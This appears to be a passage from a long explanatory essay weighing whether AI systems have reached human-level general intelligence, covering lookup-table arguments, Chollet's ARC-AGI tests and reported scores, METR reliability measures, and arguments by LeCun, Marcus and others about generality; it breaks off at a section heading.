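Some people take these figures to show that a program of reasonable size has to generalise if it does well in a long and varied conversation. It can't have stored all the answers, so it must work them out from something much shorter. By Shieber's method, a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters could hold a table covering less than three seconds of speech, or about nine words.

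The computer scientist Hector Levesque attacked Searle's answer to the systems reply with a simpler version of the Chinese room, in which the person only has to add up twenty ten-digit numbers. A book listing every possible sum would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries. A thin book could instead explain how to add one column at a time and carry, but anyone who memorised it would know how to add. Levesque argued that even in this simpler room, nobody could produce the right behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities.

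Critics of Searle say the same about conversation. They argue that a compact program could pass a Turing test only if it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Aaronson finds their argument interesting but is reluctant to conclude that such a program would be conscious merely because it was small.

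The argument from size rules out complete memorisation, but not shallow tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. ELIZA understood nothing, yet it fooled people in short conversations. Block suggests that a machine with a modest table and similar tricks might do as well as most people, who also ramble and lose concentration. So how much a program must generalise depends on how long, varied and searching the test is.

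Block also thinks the size of the table is irrelevant to his argument. Defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly is a claim about what the word means, so a single logically possible counterexample refutes it, even one that the laws of physics rule out. A defender could add to the definition that the machine must not need an exponentially growing table, but this would concede that intelligence depends partly on what goes on inside the machine, which is what Block set out to prove.

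He is right that the size of the table is irrelevant to the definition, but it does affect what anyone should conclude when a real machine gives good answers. An examiner does not have to consider a table that could not fit in the universe, just as a doctor does not have to consider a disease that could not exist.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) is not convinced that the table is stupid. He supposes that someone has a program that models a human mind, which another program could automatically convert into a table of replies. He thinks this table would be an optimised version of the model, with as much claim to mental states as the original. This is hard to accept, because a multiplication table printed by a calculator cannot itself multiply. But no programmer thought of the replies in McDermott's case, so he does show that Block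 was too quick to say that any intelligence on display must be the programmers'.

The table is also a problem for sceptics, because human conversations have a limited length, so some finite table could hold a suitable reply to everything anyone might say. Aaronson concludes that sceptics cannot simply declare it impossible for a program to pass the Turing test. They can follow Searle and say that passing is not enough, or argue that any program that passes would need an astronomical amount of computing power. He credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a variant of the second argument, in which an efficient program exists but finding it would take an astronomical amount of computing. Van Rooij and colleagues later made a similar argument.

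### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that human-level AI already exists. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. Their main argument is that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do and by how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines in the same way.

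They do not rely on any single test. Johnson, writing for the university, sets out their three tiers of evidence:

- *Turing-test level:* basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- *Expert level:* gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level:* revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

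Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university had found that judges in a Turing test picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, rather than the actual person, 73% of the time.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues' answers to several objections. Some critics say intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Others say language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues accept that these models usually act only when a user gives them a task, but compare them to the Oracle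 of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately whenever anyone asks. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence.

The answer about bodies is weaker than it looks. Hawking had a body, and he grew up walking and handling things before he became ill. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thought the usual worry is about adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, not about having limbs. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noted that the definition is about the tasks humans can do. If some of those involve moving or handling things, an alien that can only use a radio may be highly intelligent and still not meet the definition. Chen and colleagues can leave such tasks out, but then they have chosen a list that suits language models, and people dispute which tasks belong on it.

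Their answer about autonomy has a similar weakness. An oracle does not need goals to answer a question, but people also run businesses and bring up children, which involves noticing problems that nobody has mentioned and deciding what to do about them. A system that could not do this would fail at some cognitive tasks that people manage. However, waiting for a user to assign a task is not a serious shortcoming in a coding system, since most employees do the same.

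### How a system was made as evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied to the *Nature* article at Daily Nous. He thinks the look-up table proves that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour. He also denied that it is biased to judge people and machines differently. He argued that we know how we produce our own answers, at least to the extent that we know we are thinking, and we assume that other people do something similar because they are like us. We judge the same answers differently if someone might be getting them from a phone. Likewise, a glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

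Maudlin is right that this information matters, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a teacher thinks a student has a 50% chance of understanding a topic. A student who understands it would answer a certain question correctly 90% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 10% of the time. A correct answer raises the odds that the student understands to 9 to 1. Now suppose the answer is online and the student has a phone, so that even a student who understands nothing would get it right 80% of the time. A correct answer then raises the odds to only 9 to 8, so it is weak evidence of understanding.

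A language model has trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it resembles the student with the phone. But the teacher can set a question nobody has answered before. A phone would help much less with that, and a correct answer would again be good evidence of understanding. Knowing how a model was made is therefore a reason to test it on new problems, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results.

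Maudlin would not accept this. When another reader asked whether a machine very unlike us could perform well enough for him to call it intelligent on that basis alone, he said no. He also dismissed the size of the look-up table as irrelevant, because the example was only meant to show that an unintelligent system could in principle behave in the right way. He added that language models prove that such a system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He also says we should take account of all the available information, and that includes the fact that no real machine could be a look-up table that large.

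In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), the writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio makes the related argument that engineers designed language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so it is circular to use those signs as proof of thinking. This is a good objection to tests of whether a model *sounds* human, but it has less force where the result can be checked independently. Salvaggio himself says that code either runs or doesn't, and that it is hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can.

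Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied to the *Nature* article. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In an experiment from the 1960s, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Nobody would infer that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. For the same reason, Marcus and his co-authors argue, a high score on a benchmark doesn't show that a model will cope when conditions change.

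Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely mainly on an experiment by Loru and colleagues (2025), who asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. The difference was clearest when the evidence was thin or conflicting. People then often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, and mentioned the uncertainty or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident verdicts even when the evidence was explicitly described as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and his coauthors call this "epistemia", meaning that the models produce something plausible instead of weighing the evidence.

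This experiment is better evidence than a thought experiment because it links a difference in process to an observable difference. Someone who relied on a model's verdicts would be misled in the cases where a careful person would have hesitated. But a different process does not by itself mean a lack of intelligence. Block insists that the inner process matters, yet he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work quite differently. The experiment therefore counts against the models mainly because they were overconfident. Developers can measure overconfidence and train models to reduce it. If later models hesitated in the same cases as people, this experiment would no longer separate them from people, even if they still reached their verdicts in another way.

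## Generality as the dividing line

Developers can train overconfidence and many other faults out of a model once somebody has noticed them. François Chollet and others think this dependence on people is the problem. If people have to find each weakness and prepare the system to overcome it, success at any number of tasks mostly shows how much preparation people have done. Human-level intelligence would include mastering tasks that nobody had prepared the system for, as a teenager does with a new video game or a nurse does in the first weeks on an unfamiliar ward.

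This is the easiest sceptical position to test, because it predicts that systems built by present methods will do well on the kinds of task they trained on and poorly, compared with ordinary people, on new ones. Testing that prediction does not require settling what mathematics can model or whether programs understand anything.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the first-step fallacy in the 1960s, and Hubert Dreyfus returned to it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but only up to the height of the tree.

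Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI had always stalled at common sense, and that people were wrong to count each success on a narrow task as a step towards human-level AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees that this is a common mistake, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) discusses others that help to explain it. One is misjudging which tasks are hard. Holding a conversation or walking down a crowded pavement feels easy because people are unaware of most of the work their brains do, so a machine that wins at chess seems to have done the difficult part already. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that engineers could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thinks he vastly underestimated how much the brain does in that second.

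The words people use to describe what AI does can also mislead them. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises Mitchell's paper, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People might naturally call this "reading", assume that the program does something much like what a person does with a book, and so expect it to do everything else a reader can.

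The fallacy is real, but pointing it out does not prove that there is no path. Guglielmo Marconi sent radio signals a couple of kilometres in 1895 and across the Atlantic six years later. Sceptics had good reason to expect him to fail, since radio waves travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved, but they did not know that the upper atmosphere reflects the waves back down. Nobody could tell whether radio would cross an ocean from his early success, or from the objection that early success proves little. To settle such a question, people have to find out what limits the method.

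Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, proposed that the line depends on the kind of system engineers set out to build. His "core AGI hypothesis", in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), is that creating systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating systems with narrower scope and weaker generalisation. If so, a laboratory could keep improving chess programs, translators and image classifiers without learning how to build a general system. Goertzel presented the hypothesis as a working assumption that most AGI researchers share.

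The hypothesis fitted the AI of its time, when each system did one job. It is harder to apply to language models, which train on the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word but can translate, summarise and write programs. A defender can reasonably answer that predicting every sort of human writing was never narrow, because the writing covers nearly everything people do. But then the hypothesis no longer settles which side of the line a language model is on. Settling that requires defining generality and measuring it.

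### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet tried to do this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from one to the other. A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

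Both terms in the denominator are meant to stop developers from getting a high score by giving the system unlimited practice or writing a winning strategy into it.

Suppose two programs learn a card game that is new to both, and both end up winning 60% of their games against the same opponent. The first played 50 practice games and the second played five million. Suppose also that each started with prior knowledge worth 50 games, and that generalising is equally difficult for both. Dividing win rate by prior knowledge plus practice gives the first program 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 and the second 60 ÷ 5,000,050, or about 0.000012. By this measure, the first is about 50,000 times as intelligent, though the two are equally skilled. Chollet instead compares systems that start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, in which case the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent.

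*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts this definition and adds that a system that learns more efficiently can apply its intelligence to more kinds of skill. The definition does not cover everything people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that such a "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficient learning. But he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, and drawing a line requires only a good sign.

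A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute Chollet's formula for a real system. The full version measures knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest programs that would capture them, and there is no general method for finding those programs. It is also unclear how to count the text a language model trained on. If all of it counts as experience, the model scores close to zero on every task, even those it learns faster than a person does. A developer could reply that people also inherit a great deal, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet proposes testing both people and machines on tasks where such background should help little.

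### Puzzles that nobody has practised

The first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle has two to six examples of one grid turning into another, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so solving one helps little with another. In one, shapes might fall as if pulled by gravity, while in another everything but the largest shape might disappear. The puzzles require only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

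ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. The foundation that runs the tests tested every puzzle on people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that people with no training can solve all of them. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. That year, 1,455 teams competed to write a program that could do better under a tight limit on computing, and the winner scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out the scoring. For each level that a system completes, the score is

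(actions a human needed ÷ actions the system needed)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it nearly useless to try every possibility. It also brings the test close to Chollet's definition, since each action is a piece of experience and the score measures how little of it the system needed.

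The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. At the launch, the human figure for each game came from the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, instead compares the model with the median player who completed each level, which is an easier target. Comparing early and late scores therefore needs some care, but the change of baseline cannot explain much of the later rise in scores. If the median player took twice as many actions as the second-best one, the change would raise a system's score on the levels it completed at most fourfold.

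### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At the launch, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.37%, or 0.50% after the foundation revised its figures in April. The failures looked like good evidence for Chollet. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus identified by the sixth step that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to turn the bucket before pouring. The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, although it had no bricks or paddle, and wasted its moves. A system that had only stored patterns from its training data would make this kind of mistake.

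Within a few months the scores had changed completely:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
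| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI reports Astra's 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in a table in *GPT-6 Astra*. The November scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard and, for the standard harness, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each new screen, returns the model's action to the test, and determines what the model can remember between moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down, and the rest of its reasoning is lost after each action. OpenAI's adapter saves the reasoning and condenses the older part when the record gets too long. A person playing under the standard harness's limits would have to learn an unfamiliar game while forgetting, after each move, every thought they had not written down.

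OpenAI had complained about this in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), switching on the two features tripled the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. Chollet accepted part of the complaint. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allows general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC.

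Astra's score depended more on memory than on reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", but only 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many outlets did, because Sol had used the standard harness.

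Astra's score with the standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because the conditions are the same for all. Its score with the adapter is better for comparing it with people, because the people who played had their memories. ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness as well. This is a harsh requirement, since ordinary people probably wouldn't do well under it.

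With the adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that before the launch it expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and machines. It thought that even a system that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. That line lasted less than six months, although it was principled, or close to it. It was based on a fixed property that ordinary people had, and it predicted a failure that anyone could observe.

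### How far puzzle scores show generality

A system with no general ability can score high on a test of generality. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that engineers trained only on ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and it can do nothing else. New puzzles on that test are not entirely new to a model trained on similar ones. The harder rules of ARC-AGI-2 did expose the model's limits, and it solved only about 17% of those puzzles.

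People can also supply some of the intelligence through the harness. When researchers at Duke University tested Opus 4.6 with a harness handwritten for one game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. In the paper's self-reported and unverified results, the same models that had done poorly with the standard harness scored about 99% on the public games. It is hard to say how much of that result is due to the models and how much to the people who designed the harness.

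Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may also reflect training for the format. Anthropic built the model after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained it on similar games without using the real ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, independent researcher Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one Witness game, built from common mechanics, before making its first move, but did worse than the model it replaced on another that combined rules in a less usual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type, although he cannot tell from his test what Anthropic did.

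*ARC Prize 2025* had already argued that AI systems reasoned well only where their knowledge was good. The Witness result supports that view for Opus 5. It provides little evidence about Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 score was twice as high. A tie between models on a small private test is also weaker evidence than a large difference on a public one.

ARC Prize is cautious about Astra because the games in the tests are closed and deterministic, not because of this kind of suspicion. Starting a business or caring for a sick relative is neither, and a system might be far better at learning games than at learning to do those things. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it regards the tests as a way to find what is still missing.

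That is a fair reason, and the foundation had already urged caution at the launch, before it knew the results. But the next test, ARC-AGI-4, deserves some scrutiny. Faisal writes that it is planned for early 2027 and will aim at an "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. A great merit of the tests so far is that untrained members of the public could pass them. If the same people can pass ARC-AGI-4, it will be another fair trial of the method claim. If only inventors can pass it, the test will put most people on the same side of the line as the machines.

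Trials on tasks other than puzzles are less exact, but they meet the complaint that puzzles are too tidy. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a series of odd jobs and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked it to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the lights and the knob, and wrote six working games at the first attempt. Told to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about planned public works, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, under a definition that covers only intellectual work on a computer. He still found important areas where it fell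 well behind people, but says these weaknesses are no longer simple mistakes and have become harder to describe.

One person's trials of one model cannot establish a success rate, and they don't show whether the newsletter would make money. But nobody trains a model to convert that keyboard, so anyone who says current systems can only repeat what they have practised has to explain how this one did it.

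### Learning on the job

A job takes months to master, far longer than the minutes a game takes. After a model's training ends, its parameters normally stay fixed, so what it learns during a task exists only in the text it is processing and is lost when the task ends. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week will usually know better by the second, without anyone writing the lesson down. This difference is probably the best remaining argument for the method claim. GPT-5 also did worst on memory when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it against their definition of AGI.

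The reply is that a model can keep records and consult them. OpenAI's adapter does this in a small way. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and her co-authors went further and won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC competition. They gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code. A model that can thoroughly search a complete record might not need to remember anything the way humans do.

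The strength of this reply depends on what has to be learned. A diary can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but it is much worse for the kind of skill Dreyfus described, which a driver learns by practice and could not write down. Someone who had to look up everything they had learned since January would also work slowly. Engineers could instead update the parameters as the model works, but new training tends to damage what a network has already learned. The sceptic makes a clear prediction that an AI system should improve less than a new recruit over six months in the same job. The ARC tests do not run for long enough to check this.

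### Reliability

A person who can do something once can usually do it again, but a model may fail at a task it has already done well. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a given level. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two working days. Its 80% horizon is only about 3 hours.

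Part of that gap would exist even if the model had the same chance of failing in every hour of work. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of 16 × 0.32, or about 5 hours. The measured 80% horizon is even shorter, which suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length. But METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so the comparison is rough.

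A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives its results on a test that requires finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. If every question were equally hard, it would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt, and an analyst with that record would still need supervision.

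Human analysts may need supervision too. They also make slips in spreadsheets and sometimes fail at two-day projects, and neither figure has a human baseline for comparison. Unreliability separates machines from people only if people are more reliable at the same work. Where they are, the difference is one of degree, and it has been shrinking. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about three and a half hours. Within a year, another model could complete tasks of nearly that length about 80% of the time. A sceptic who treats unreliability as a lasting line would have to explain why the improvement should stop short of human reliability.

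### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that language models become less reliable as their answers get longer. A model produces its answer one word at a time, and each word has some chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is 1% and errors can't be corrected, a 100-word answer will stay on course about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-word answer only 0.004% of the time. On this reasoning, no amount of extra training would make long answers dependable, because with any error rate above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go off course.

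LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. A person who says something wrong can stop and correct it, and so can a model that checks its work. If his assumptions held, models would almost never write a working program a thousand lines long, yet they now do so every day. Errors do accumulate, as METR's results confirm, but much more slowly than his calculation implies.

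LeCun also argues that most of what people know about the world never passes through language. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times more than the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large language model. He concludes that machines will need to learn this knowledge from something like video. He wants to build systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to plan.

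Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of those bytes and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. They do have touch and hearing, which LeCun could mention in his defence, but these carry far less information than sight, so the number of bytes cannot be what matters. There is also some evidence that language models acquire the internal models LeCun says they need. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. A grid of coloured squares is very much simpler than a kitchen, however. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it never explicitly trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, and that it beat most specialised systems on a simulated two-armed robot. If independent researchers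 confirm this, it will be a better answer to LeCun than any puzzle. LeCun has not changed his mind. In September 2026, the magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. (He also denies that people are general, but his case against language models does not depend on it.)

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise only to things that resemble their training examples. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. People who see a few examples realise that the output is always the same as the input. When Marcus gave the network an odd number, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. The part of the network responsible for the last digit had never had to produce a 1, and nothing the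 network had learned about the other digits carried over. Marcus concluded that a general system needs symbols and rules that apply to any value, as in algebra, and he has long recommended combining these with neural networks.

Modern language models use the same parameters at every position in a text, so they can apply what they learned about one digit to another, and they copy odd numbers without difficulty. Marcus can point to later failures of the same type, including the models that wrongly identified Breakout. His *Nature* reply to Chen and colleagues, written with two co-authors, also says that good scores do not show how a model will handle changed conditions, but Astra handled the changes from one ARC-AGI-3 game to the next.

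In one experiment, testers let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Marcus might take some satisfaction in this, since a neural network was working with explicit symbols and rules, much as he recommended. But the network wrote the symbolic part itself when the task required it, so nobody had to design the combination. Astra also scored 99.9% in the main test, where it couldn't run code.

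So it matters what "present methods" includes. The systems that sceptics dismissed a few years ago learned mainly by predicting text. Astra and its rivals were also trained at length by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and they keep notes, condense them and use tools. Chollet could say that text prediction alone was a dead end and that developers had to add to it. He may well be right, but the additions were made to language models, so the money spent on those models was not wasted. If "present methods" means whatever laboratories are doing at the time, every improvement counts as a new method and no result can refute the claim. A sceptic can avoid this by saying in advance what is missing, as LeCun does when he says that machines must learn from something richer than text.

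## The view that there is no single human level

Yann LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. Other researchers say there is no single human level for a machine to reach. If there is no such level, "human-level AI" has no definite meaning, and nobody can say where narrow AI ends and human-level AI begins.

LeCun's denial differs from the claim that there is no human level, because people could be highly specialised and still set a definite standard. The decathlon leaves out most sports, yet it has an exact world record because its organisers fixed a list of events and a rule for adding up the points. Nobody has fixed a comparable list of tasks and scoring rule for human intelligence.

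### Whether people are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues that human generality is an illusion. People call human intelligence general partly because an educated adult can do many different things, and partly because people can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper calls both reasons circular, because the tasks that come to mind are the ones people can do. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. Programmers can now fairly easily write a program that plays far better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

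*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes another example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed way. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A learning program that did not rely on this arrangement would learn from the shuffled picture as easily as from the original.

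Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Programs can estimate from a photograph of someone's retina whether that person smokes, and can work out a password from the sound of typing. He thinks no unaided person could learn to do either, and concludes that people are not general. He also imagines a company that releases a human-level AI and, when a customer complains that it can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number, explains that most people can't either. An AI that met his definition of AGI would outdo people at so many things that it would already be superintelligent.

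Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis says the brain is general in a more modest sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

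A simple example shows how few possible tasks people can learn by finding a pattern. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no after hearing ten yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of facts, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different rules for answering. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so people and machines alike could learn them only by memorising every answer. If nothing can be general by this standard, the standard cannot separate people from machines, and Hassabis is right to want a weaker one.

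Goldfeder and colleagues accept that complete generality is out of reach for machines too. They propose to drop the word "generality" and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to beat people at any human task and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns. This is close to Chollet's approach, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against people.

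These arguments show that human abilities cover a small part of what is possible, but not that "human level" is meaningless. LeCun himself has said that there may be such a thing as human-level AI, though there is no such thing as AGI.

### Moravec's paradox

A better reason to doubt that there is a single human level is that different tasks are hard for machines and for people. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly developed and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are not yet very good at it and find it hard.

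Moravec later described human abilities as a landscape and the progress of computers as a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands about half a century before he wrote, and had now reached the foothills. In this picture, machines pass people at one ability after another, with decades between the first and the last, so there is no particular date when they reach human level.

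Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox and that it cannot predict which problems will be easy for AI. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth working on. Such a choice could produce the pattern. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Knowing that a task is easy for people then doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. But researchers may ignore the tasks that are easy for both, because there is nothing left to do, and those that are hard for both, because they seem hopeless. Each of the 50 remaining tasks is easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

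This is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting. Moravec placed social interaction among the hardest abilities for machines, yet they could hold a conversation before they could reliably clear a table. But machines can have uneven abilities whether or not his explanation is right. *A Definition of AGI* awards up to ten points for each of ten abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and six for hearing. It got four each for vision, working memory and recalling what it knows, three for speed, and none for storing new memories, for a total of 57%. Newer models would get different marks, but a single total would hide the differences between abilities just as much.

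Human abilities may be just as uneven as those of machines. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that machines look uneven because people have made themselves the standard. A person reasons flexibly but can store very little information, yet people rarely call that a gap in human intelligence.

### How the scoring rule decides the verdict

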